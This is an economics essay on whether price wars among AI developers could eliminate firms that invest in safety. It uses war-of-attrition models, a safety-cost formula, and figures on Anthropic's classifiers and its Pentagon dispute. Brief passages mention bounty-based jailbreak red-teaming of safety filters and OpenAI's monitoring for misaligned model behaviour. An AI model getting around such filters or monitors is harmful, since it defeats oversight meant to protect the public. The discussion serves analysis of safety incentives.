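# Wars of attrition in AI markets and the survival of firms that invest in safety

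## What a war of attrition is and how it could drive out careful AI developers

A war of attrition is a contest in which each side loses something for as long as it stays, and the last one left wins the prize. Biologists first used the idea to explain how animals settle disputes without fighting. Economists later applied it to firms that keep operating at a loss because each expects its rivals to give up first. A firm can give up, or exit, by closing, selling itself, merging, or ceasing to build leading products.

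If AI developers are in a contest like this, a developer that spends more on safety loses more each year than an otherwise identical rival. It may run out of money first, or it may stop the extra spending to stay in the contest. The evidence that a developer is careful is what it spends, delays or refuses, not what it says about itself.

### The contest between animals

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analyzed contests without physical contact, which he called "displays". The animal that continues longer wins, but neither animal recovers the time and energy it spent. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) restated his model under its current name, the war of attrition.

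Suppose winning is worth *v* to each animal, and each decides beforehand the largest loss it will accept. The first chooses *m₁* and the second chooses a smaller amount, *m₂*. The contest ends when the second animal retreats. By then each has lost *m₂*, so the first ends up with *v* − *m₂* and the second with −*m₂*.

The stable strategy is to choose *m* at random. If every animal in a population picked the same *m*, a newcomer that held out slightly longer would win every time. If that shared *m* were more than half of *v*, the average contestant would lose by taking part, and an animal that retreated at once would also do better. For a random choice to be stable, the average gain from staying a little longer must equal the added cost, which happens only if the opponent's chance of retreating, per unit of cost, is always 1/*v*. The waiting times then follow the exponential distribution *p(x)*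 = (1/*v*)·e^(−*x*/*v*). Because the chance of retreating is constant, an animal that has displayed for an hour is no closer to quitting than one that has just begun.

On average, neither animal gains, because by the time one gives up, each has lost a mean of *v*/2 from waiting, and their combined losses equal the value of the prize. Maynard Smith recognized that this looks absurd and answered that *v* measures the difference between winning and losing. When two birds dispute a territory, the loser still breeds elsewhere, but less successfully. Likewise, a firm's prize is the value of having the market to itself or sharing it with fewer competitors once a rival leaves, minus what the firm could have got by leaving, for instance by selling itself.

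Maynard Smith also argued that an animal should not reveal how long it means to stay. An honest announcement only helps the opponent, and if announcements carried no penalty, every animal would announce that it will go on forever. For the same reason, a developer's public vow to compete to the end is weak evidence that it will.

His last result makes the outcome hard to predict. If the contestants can see some difference between them, such as who arrived first, a convention that the later arrival retreats at once is stable, even if arriving first confers no strength. The opposite convention is stable too. Nalebuff and Riley studied contestants who each know privately how much the prize is worth to them, and found a continuum of such asymmetric equilibria. The logic of the contest alone therefore doesn't imply that the side with higher costs quits first.

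### From animals to AI developers

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the war of attrition from Maynard Smith's work to industrial economics, where Fudenberg and Tirole used it in 1986 to model exit from declining industries. A firm that stays in the market takes yearly losses, much as an animal uses up its strength by continuing to display, and exit corresponds to the animal's retreat. Fudenberg and Koh apply the idea to AI, but they study when firms stop advancing a technology whose development may end in disaster for all of them, rather than when firms leave a market. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second. In a price war, by contrast, firms lose money while they wait, and a firm that exits no longer competes at the front of the market.

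OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the leading models in late 2026. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* recounted in April how the lead passed between the three within about half a year. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, also compete on price, according to the Japanese trade column *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (クラウド Watch, 2026). Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and sell access to, compete on price as well. The best known is the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

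AI models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Developers charge business customers per million tokens, with separate rates for text sent in, text the model writes, and text kept from an earlier request. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists these rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5, $30 and $0.50, so a request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs eight cents. Consumers can pay by the month instead. Google cut the price of its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June 2026, according to *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

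### The four premises of the worry

The argument that a price war could remove careful developers, or remove their care, needs four premises:

1. Safety costs a developer more than it earns.
2. Price cuts remove the margin that paid for it.
3. Losses decide who leaves.
4. The firms that stay cut what they can, safety included.

Economists and safety researchers dispute every one of them.

The net cost in the opening premise is the safety tax, meaning the money, speed or sales a developer gives up to make its systems safer, minus what safety brings in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, warn that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation may fall behind firms that put speed first. Holding a model back for more testing can lose a developer market share. Many of the harms also fall on people who are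 not customers, so preventing them earns the developer nothing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds more mixed results in a game-theoretic model of one model provider and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, since it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. This supports the premise, because the firms at issue here are the providers. But the result concerns incentives, and a provider that underinvests may still find some safety work profitable.

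*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a commodity trap, in which competition from open-weight models drives prices toward marginal cost (the cost of serving one more request) while fixed costs stay enormous. Safety research and pre-release testing are largely fixed costs. A developer pays for them whether it sells a billion tokens or a trillion, and can recover them only from the gap between price and marginal cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, said OpenAI and Anthropic were driving down their own ability to profit.

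A price cut does not always reduce the margin, though. Both companies attributed their September price cuts to lower operating costs. If the cost of a token falls by as many cents as its price, the margin per token stays the same. But if price and cost both halve, the margin in cents also halves, and the developer must sell twice as many tokens to pay for the same safety team. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason that margins can survive, even where tokens sell like a commodity. Customers whose software relies on one developer's interfaces and stored memory find it troublesome to switch.

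Losses force a firm out of the market when it runs out of money. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) explains that this happens when a firm that finances itself exhausts its retained earnings, or when a firm that needs outside money can no longer raise it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting over prices while having to show Wall Street sustainable businesses before planned share listings, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). But losses won't force a developer out as long as investors keep funding it. A war of attrition also requires that outlasting a rival be worth the losses. Axios reported that many in the industry are betting that several developers can win, and that one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried about a single dominant firm. If the market has lasting room for several developers, outlasting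 a rival is worth less, so firms have less reason to lose money trying.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly judgment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms' survival motives probably compound the effect of competition and push care about rare, extreme harms further below the efficient level. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent traced quite severe scenarios to "corner-cutting on safety" and pressure to deploy. By contrast, another comment said that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they fear the backlash. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5.5, which Nolan reported, is also hard to square with the idea that developers simply cut safety work. The model cost around 40% less to run than its predecessor, and the company said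 it had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date. However, Anthropic gave no budget in that statement, so we can't tell from it whether safety spending rose or fell.

### Survival without intention

The first three premises together describe selection, in which the mix of firms changes because some kinds leave more often than others. This can happen even if nobody decides to be less careful. The classic statement of this idea in economics is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950).

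Alchian argued that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever they intended. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In his business example, which is closer to the case of AI developers, wages rise and every businessman says, perhaps truthfully, that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that use less labor now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm uses less labor even if no firm has changed. With safety staff in place of labor, this example matches the worry about AI developers, except that it lacks the fourth premise.

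Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they were maximizers. Later work weakened the claim. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that maximizing expected profit does not give a firm the best odds of long-run survival. A profit maximizer pays out its spare cash as dividends, and a run of bad years can then bankrupt it. In 2002, Blume and Easley also showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between firms, and this changes how profitable each firm is relative to the others. If investors hold mistaken expectations, a firm's survival depends on how its backers fare. The lowest-cost firm therefore tends to survive, but there are known exceptions, and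 they are likely to occur in an industry that runs on outside capital.

Alchian warned that a firm can survive by luck alone. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the first winner is back to even. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, though the game involves no skill. Alchian wrote that one can infer nothing from a firm's long survival without knowing how many firms started. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, the exit of one careful firm could also be due to chance.

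### Firm S, firm U and the two traces

Two hypothetical developers illustrate the difference between selection and adaptation. Firm S loses $6 billion a year, including $1 billion spent on safety. Firm U loses $5 billion a year and spends nothing comparable on safety. The prize for winning is worth $60 billion to either firm. Ignoring interest, S's losses would equal the prize after ten years and U's after twelve.

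If both lost $5 billion a year, Maynard Smith's formula would give each an exit rate (the chance per year that a firm still in the market leaves) of 5/60, or about 8%. The first exit would come after six years on average, by which time the two firms would have lost a combined $60 billion. S's extra billion makes the firms unequal, but it takes further argument to show that S must leave first.

Average safety spending across the two firms is $0.5 billion a year. If S leaves, the average falls to zero even though U has changed nothing. If S instead stays and cancels its safety program, the average also falls to zero, but both firms remain in business. The fourth premise describes this second kind of change, called adaptation, in which surviving firms change what they do, such as cutting safety spending to stay in the market.

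An industry-wide average can't separate selection from adaptation. Under selection, firms that spent more on safety should make up a larger share of exits than of the industry, while the survivors' safety budgets hold steady. Under adaptation, a single firm changes over time, with a smaller safety budget, a shorter testing period or fewer refusals. Adaptation can also spread by imitation. Alchian noted that firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, and a rival might copy U's thin safety program even if it didn't contribute to U's success.

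Selection pressure can also be hard to see because firms adapt to it. Once S cuts its $1 billion in safety spending, it loses no more than U and no longer has a special reason to leave. If no careful developer has ever left a market, safety may be cheap there, or every developer under pressure may have already cut its safety spending.

### The order of the steps

Judging a real market takes several steps, and the early answers determine how much the later ones matter.

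1. Measure what safety costs. If it brings in as much as it takes, S has no handicap and the argument for selection stops there.
2. Work out which firm leaves first. This decides whether a handicap of that size makes exit more likely, and by how much.
3. Allow for rich rivals. A deep pocket (reserves or other income that let a firm bear losses longer than its rivals) may matter far more than the safety tax. Low prices may also be predatory, meaning that a firm sells below cost to make a rival leave and plans to earn the loss back afterwards.
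4. Work out how much safety a competing firm would choose. Competition may lower that level, or raise it, even when nobody is close to exit.
5. Read prices, losses and cash reserves. These decide whether the developers are in a war of attrition at all, and how many years each could last without new money.
6. Read the exits, takeovers and mergers for signs of selection.
7. Check the survivors' safety spending and practice for signs of adaptation.
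8. Compare with laboratory games and other industries, which offer many more contests than the AI market has had.
9. Choose a remedy. A safety floor, a minimum level of safety that every developer in a market must meet, narrows the cost gap between S and U and limits how far either can cut. Where no such rule is within reach, the remaining choice is how to protect a single developer that pays more.

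## Measuring what safety costs a developer

A developer's safety tax for one year is:

*T* = *F* + *cQ* + *D* + *mR* − *B*

*F* is the fixed cost of safety staff and testing. Safety filters add a cost *c* to each answer, and *Q* is the number of answers. *D* is the margin lost by releasing models late. *R* is the revenue a developer turns down on safety grounds, and *m* is the share of that revenue it would have kept after paying to serve those customers. *B* is the margin that safety brings in.

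These costs hurt a developer in different ways during a price war. A cost per answer raises the lowest price the developer can charge without losing money on each sale, and the total grows if lower prices increase use. A fixed cost doesn't change that price, but it shortens the developer's runway, which is its cash reserves divided by its yearly cash burn (cash spent minus cash received). If firms S and U each held $18 billion and their losses were all in cash, S would last 3 years and U 3.6, so S's safety program would shorten its runway by about seven months. If a developer delays a model, it misses sales at today's prices and releases the model after prices have fallen. Revenue the developer refuses may go to a rival and lengthen that rival's runway.

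S's $1 billion might break down like this. The 1% for filters is a published figure, and the rest are made up.

| Part | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and testing | 400 people at $1 million each, plus $200 million of computing | $600 million |
| Filters | 1% of the $10 billion S spends on computing its answers | $100 million |
| Delay | Two months, at $90 million of margin a month | $180 million |
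| Refused revenue | $300 million, of which S would have kept 40% | $120 million |

### Staff and testing

An outsider usually has to estimate the fixed cost from headcount and computing, as in the table. If a developer publishes the share of its staff or computing that goes to safety, an outsider first needs to check which total the share refers to, because 1% of all computing can be the same amount as 10% of research computing.

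*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 405 people were invited to break a prototype of Anthropic's safety filters for bounties of up to $15,000. The paper estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. At $200 an hour, that time would cost less than $1 million, so outside testing of a single safeguard is cheap for a firm that loses billions. The firm probably spends far more on computing and on salaries for the researchers who design the safeguard, and the hours of testing don't help to estimate either.

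### Filters on every answer

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, also provide the best figures for the cost per answer. They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one filter on the user's request and another on the model's answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the pair added 23.7% to the computing needed for answers and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) with the filters, compared with 14% without them.

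In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair of filters with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more. They then tried two stages, in which a small filter screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

In the final design, a probe screens traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate filter. The probe is a simple calculation on internal signals the model already produces as it writes. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a filter.

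| System | Computing, with the older pair of filters as 100% | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single filter reading both sides | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the older filters, not by the model. If the older filters added 23.7%, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports roughly 1% extra computing for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold saving, measured against the single filter that used 50% more computing. From the first published version to the last, the extra computing fell about 24-fold.

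Suppose an answer costs four cents to compute. The first filters raise the break-even price to 4.95 cents, so a rival without filters can charge almost a cent less and still cover its costs. The later filters raise it to 4.04 cents. The first filters would have cost firm S $2.37 billion a year, more than twice its whole safety budget, compared with $100 million for the later ones. A regulator who uses the 2025 figure would greatly overstate firms' disadvantage from using filters.

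A developer may also lose customers by refusing harmless requests. Anthropic reports that these refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older pair of filters in the later comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the new design.

The 1% figure may be a low estimate of the whole safety cost per answer, because it covers only weapons-related filters. It also applies to a large model, and the same filter would make up a larger share of the cost of running a cheaper one. If a model becomes 40% cheaper to run and the filter doesn't, the filter's share rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Other monitoring can cost more. OpenAI checks for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, and describes the computing cost as "significant". Outsiders can't use the formula without a number, so a regulator would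 have to ask OpenAI for one.

Better hardware could lower these costs. Many filters are small models, and *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) estimates that a chip designed around one small model could generate text with 690 times less energy than an Nvidia B300 when each serves twelve users. However, the chip exists only as a design, and the estimate comes from the company developing it.

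### Delayed releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of unknown software vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from public release. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the decision as a sign that such risks are no longer hypothetical. The decision also illustrates a cost that never appears in a developer's accounts, because they don't record lost sales.

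The estimated cost of a delay is the margin the model would have earned each month, multiplied by the number of months, minus what the developer earned anyway. Some customers keep paying for the older model while they wait. A developer can also offer a withheld model to selected users, and by August the US government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The estimate should also include the loss from customers who left during the delay and didn't return. This loss matters most when rivals are close. The lead changes hands so often that a two-month delay can use up much of the time a new model would have spent in front.

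The delay must also be due to safety. If a model was late because the developer lacked the computing power to serve it, the lost margin is not a safety cost.

### Refused revenue and the Pentagon dispute

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how a developer turned down business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate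 the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems on national-security grounds. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Hegseth had said that defense contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reported in March that, according to Anthropic, the formal designation applied only to work on defense contracts.

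The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures challenged in her court, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

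On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

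Estimates of the loss differ by more than a factor of ten. The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 defense revenue might be at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also quotes his estimate of a reduction of "multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business.

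Both of Rao's figures are forecasts by a company that was seeking relief in court. The larger one allowed for customers reading the ban as broadly as possible, which they have less reason to do since Lin's ruling. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, which it later upheld. It called the danger to Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The same judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

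The better starting estimate for 2026 is therefore hundreds of millions of dollars, though the cost could be higher. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October share prospectus still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

These figures are for revenue, but the safety tax includes only the margin on that revenue. If Anthropic would have kept 40 cents of each dollar, losing $300 million of revenue would cost it $120 million. If a price war had already cut the margin to 10 cents, the cost would fall to $30 million.

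How much of the loss was a cost of safety is also debatable. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors, so even a complete victory in court would not restore the contract. Losing the contract is plainly a cost of refusing certain uses. Whether the other losses are too depends on what the government was punishing. If Lin is right that it was punishing criticism, a developer that quietly refused the same uses might have lost only the contract. On the appeals court's reasoning, the restrictions themselves helped to justify the exclusion, so another developer that insisted on them could lose as much. An analyst should list the lost contract and the other losses separately.

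### What safety earns

CNAS divides the AI market by type of buyer, drawing on dozens of interviews with developers, investors, officials and others. It expects government and enterprise customers to be more risk-averse than consumers. Consumers often know less than the developer about how safe a product is, and some of the harm may fall on other people. So a developer that sells mainly to businesses should recover more of its safety spending than one that sells mainly to consumers. A developer can also earn money indirectly by using its models internally, for example to target advertisements better. No outside customer is then asking for safety, and CNAS warns that governments will find the risks hard to manage.

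The Pentagon dispute complicates what CNAS expects of governments. A cautious buyer wants a product that won't fail or leak its secrets, but it may resent limits on how it can use the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also wanted fewer restrictions, though its case was milder. It used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

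Security work has a better record of bringing in sales. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude gained the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified government work, and the $200 million agreement followed a month later. This is evidence that some buyers require security, but weaker evidence that they pay more for it, because suppliers can't charge extra for meeting a requirement that all of them must meet.

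Showing that buyers pay a premium for safety would take evidence such as customers choosing the more expensive of two equally capable models because it is safer. Caution among buyers doesn't establish this. Without such evidence, it makes sense to start *B* at zero and raise it for each contract that safety work demonstrably won or kept.

S could conceivably earn back the $1 billion it spends on safety. If it sold $20 billion a year, a 5% price premium would cover that amount, provided no customers left. At unchanged prices and a 40% margin, it would need $2.5 billion of extra sales. If safety brought in $400 million of margin, S would lose $5.6 billion a year instead of $6 billion, and its safety tax would be $600 million.

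Insurers could in principle also reward safety with lower premiums, but developers can't get that discount for catastrophic AI incidents because nobody sells the cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover such an incident.

### What to leave out

A developer's reputation for safety should be counted separately from its spending on safety. Nolan counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in Anthropic's prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those pages cost little to write, as did Amodei's essays on AI and surveillance, and companies preparing to sell shares routinely warn investors about risks. Only the cost of the refusal that followed the essays belongs in the formula. If the reputation brings in customers, the margin they add goes in *B*.

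Reliability is harder to separate, because customers want a coding model that doesn't delete their files and firm U would pay for that work too. Spending counts as part of the tax only if a developer that cared about safety solely for the sake of its sales wouldn't do it. Training a model to follow its users' intentions is mostly excluded by this test. Screening for weapons recipes mostly counts, since the people it protects are rarely the ones paying for the answer. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare falls in between, because it rested on Claude's unreliability but the customer was willing to take the risk.

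Research that makes a model safer may also make it better or cheaper, and an analyst can easily count that benefit twice. For example, Anthropic's probe, which helped to cut the cost of the filters, builds on its interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Suppose a $100 million research program produces methods that the product team would have paid $60 million for. The safety tax is then $40 million. An analyst who enters the full $100 million under *F* must enter the $60 million under *B*. If the analyst deducts the $60 million from *F* and also enters it under *B*, the program will appear to earn $20 million.

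## Working out which firm leaves first

Firm S loses $6 billion a year and firm U loses $5 billion, yet S is slightly more likely to survive in the simplest model of the contest, where each firm knows the other's finances. Many theorists distrust that result, and in the models they prefer, the weaker firm usually leaves first, often immediately. But these models differ on what makes a firm weak, and a $1 billion safety tax is only one possible cause.

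### Exit rates when both firms know the losses

Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, extends Maynard Smith's formula to firms that have different losses and prizes and know each other's. Suppose a firm loses *c* a year and values the prize at *V*, and its rival's exit rate is *h*. By waiting a short time *dt*, the firm loses *c·dt* and has a chance *h·dt* of winning *V*. If waiting is worth more than it costs, the firm never leaves. If it's worth less, the firm leaves immediately. The firm is willing to leave at a random moment only if the two amounts are equal:

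*c* = *hV*, or *h* = *c*/*V*

So each firm's loss determines its rival's exit rate. S loses $6 billion a year, so U must leave at a rate of 6/60, or 10% a year. U loses $5 billion, so S must leave at 5/60, or 8.3%. The two rates add up to 18.3%, so the first exit comes after about five and a half years on average. U leaves first in 10/18.3 of cases, which gives S a 54.5% chance of outlasting U. Without the safety tax, both firms would leave at 8.3% a year and S's chance would be 50%.

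The tax leaves S's exit rate unchanged and raises U's, although U's finances are the same as before. U's rate rises because S won't keep paying $6 billion a year unless U is likely enough to leave. If U's rate were 9%, S would expect to gain $5.4 billion from a year of waiting, less than the $6 billion it pays, and would leave at once. If U's rate were 11%, S would expect to gain $6.6 billion and would never leave. S is willing to leave at random only if U's rate is 10%, and U is willing to leave at random only if S does too.

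As in Maynard Smith's contest, neither firm gains on average. S is more likely to win, and its winnings average $32.7 billion (54.5% of the prize), but its losses while waiting average the same amount.

A larger safety tax makes the result stranger, because it raises S's chance of survival. The example assumes that both firms value the prize at $60 billion, but S might keep its safety program after winning. At 10% interest, a program that costs $1 billion a year forever costs $10 billion in today's money, which would cut S's prize to $50 billion. U's exit rate would then be 6/50, or 12%, and S would survive 59% of the time.

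### Why theorists distrust this equilibrium

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the result "quirky". One reason to doubt it is that U has no incentive to choose 10% over 9% or 11%, since it breaks even at any of those rates. Yet the equilibrium holds only if U chooses 10%.

The same game also has equilibria in which one firm leaves immediately. If S is sure that U will stay for at least ten years, S should leave today, because ten years of losses would use up the whole prize. Likewise, U should leave today if it is sure that S will stay for at least twelve years. Either belief is consistent with what the firms then do.

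Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out every equilibrium of the two-firm game and found a continuous range of them between these extremes. One firm may leave at the start with some probability, and if it stays, both firms then leave at the constant rates. If S has an 8.3% chance of leaving at the start, its chance of survival falls from 54.5% to 50%. Since either firm may leave at the start, with any probability, S's chance of survival could be anything from zero to 100%. The 54.5% figure applies only if neither firm has any chance of leaving at the start.

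A fixed end date usually removes the random waiting if the firms are unequal. Suppose the contest must end in ten years, with a coin toss to decide the winner if both firms remain. A place in the coin toss is worth $30 billion. S would therefore rather stay once five years or less remain, and U would rather stay once six years or less remain. When between five and six years remain, U is certain to stay, so S should leave. Just before that, U knows that S is about to leave, so U stays and S should again leave. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so S leaves on the first day. The outcome would be the same if the deadline were a century away. Hendricks and colleagues note an exception for contests in which the gain from winning shrinks to nothing as the deadline approaches.

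Random changes in the market can have a similar effect. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, modeled two firms whose profits rise and fall with market conditions and that would get different amounts by leaving. Each firm has a level of market conditions below which it would quit if it knew its rival never would. This level is higher for the firm with the better alternative, such as a higher offer from a buyer. Both firms would have to leave at random in the same conditions, and each would have to do so in all conditions below its own level and in no others, so they cannot both leave at random if their levels differ.

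Georgiadis and colleagues don't settle who leaves, though. There is always an equilibrium in which the firm with the better alternative leaves first. If the firms are similar enough, there is also one in which the other firm does. So if S's researchers would fetch a higher price in a takeover than U's, S may leave earlier, whatever its safety program costs. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, gets a single equilibrium from a model in which the cost of fighting changes over time and both sides can see it. Each side surrenders when conditions turn bad enough for it, and otherwise both fight on. An outsider can therefore look for the bad news that precedes an exit.

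### When each firm knows only its own costs

Developers don't publish everything they spend, so a model with hidden costs is closer to the real market. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. The longer its rival stays, the more each firm suspects that the rival's costs are low. Fudenberg and Tirole also assume that either firm might have costs so low that it would do best to stay forever. This assumption leaves only one equilibrium, because a firm can no longer threaten to fight forever without the risk that its rival will never leave.

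A simplified calculation shows how hidden costs affect S. The prize would cover ten years of S's losses and twelve of U's. Suppose each firm knows its own figure and thinks the other's follows an exponential distribution with a mean of eleven years. If both use the same strategy, firms with low figures leave early, and the annual exit rate among the remaining firms falls from 21% after one year to 10% after four and a half. S then leaves, because staying is worthwhile for it only while the rate is above 10%. U needs only 8.3% and would have stayed for six and a half years.

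In this calculation S always loses to U. If S dropped its safety program, its figure would rise to twelve years and it would wait two years longer. The formula *h* = *c*/*V* still applies, but it now determines when each firm stops waiting, and the firm with the higher loss stops sooner.

The calculation holds only if neither firm expects the other to be weaker. That is hard to believe when one firm is a developer that publishes its testing and turns down contracts. Myatt studied the case where the two sides have different reputations. Each side privately knows how much the prize is worth to it relative to its costs, but everyone knows that one side is more likely to value it very highly. He then removed the empty threats by adding a small chance that a side can't quit, a long time limit, or a small extra cost for planning to stay longer. As the addition shrinks toward zero, the side with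 the weaker reputation almost always leaves at the start, even if it is actually stronger.

Only a firm with a very large prize relative to its losses would carry out a threat to fight for a very long time. Such firms are rare, but the side with the stronger reputation is many times more likely to be one, so the other side's threat isn't believable and it gives in. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson reached a related result earlier, in *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”*, for contestants with known payoffs. If there is some chance that each side is irrationally stubborn, the weaker side may concede immediately, and greater impatience makes a side weaker.

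In these models, S leaves first and early if rivals regard its safety program as a lasting handicap. But Myatt's own examples show that the exit is instant only in the limiting case. In one example, the weaker side's average prize is two-thirds of the stronger side's, and the time limit is about twenty times as long as it would take for the costs of fighting to equal the weaker side's typical prize. If the weaker side has its median prize, it has a 37% chance of actually being the stronger side, but it wins only 15% of the time. A bad reputation therefore more than halves its chance of winning, but defeat is still far from certain.

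Uncertainty about a firm's prize also affects its reputation. Myatt found that when prizes are normally distributed, the side whose prize is more uncertain counts as stronger even if its average is lower, because it is more likely to value the prize very highly. So S might outlast U if rivals thought S's research could prove either worthless or enormously valuable. Because rivals' beliefs affect who leaves first, a developer in a price war has a reason to understate what safety costs it. This is a reason for analysts to be cautious when a developer says its safety work pays for itself.

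Myatt also offers an explanation for why real contests last. If the firms expect news about their relative strength, the weaker one may stay in the hope that the news will reverse the ranking. This fits AI well, because a developer that looks weak now may be in the lead six months later.

### Why the larger firm may leave a shrinking market

Size can also decide which firm leaves first. *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) models a market in which demand keeps falling and firms have the same cost per unit but different sizes. It finds a single equilibrium, in which the larger firm leaves first. The larger firm needs more demand to cover its costs, even without rivals, so as demand falls there comes a time when only the smaller firm could still make money alone. The larger firm knows it can't win after that date, so, as with the fixed deadline, it has no reason to fight beforehand either.

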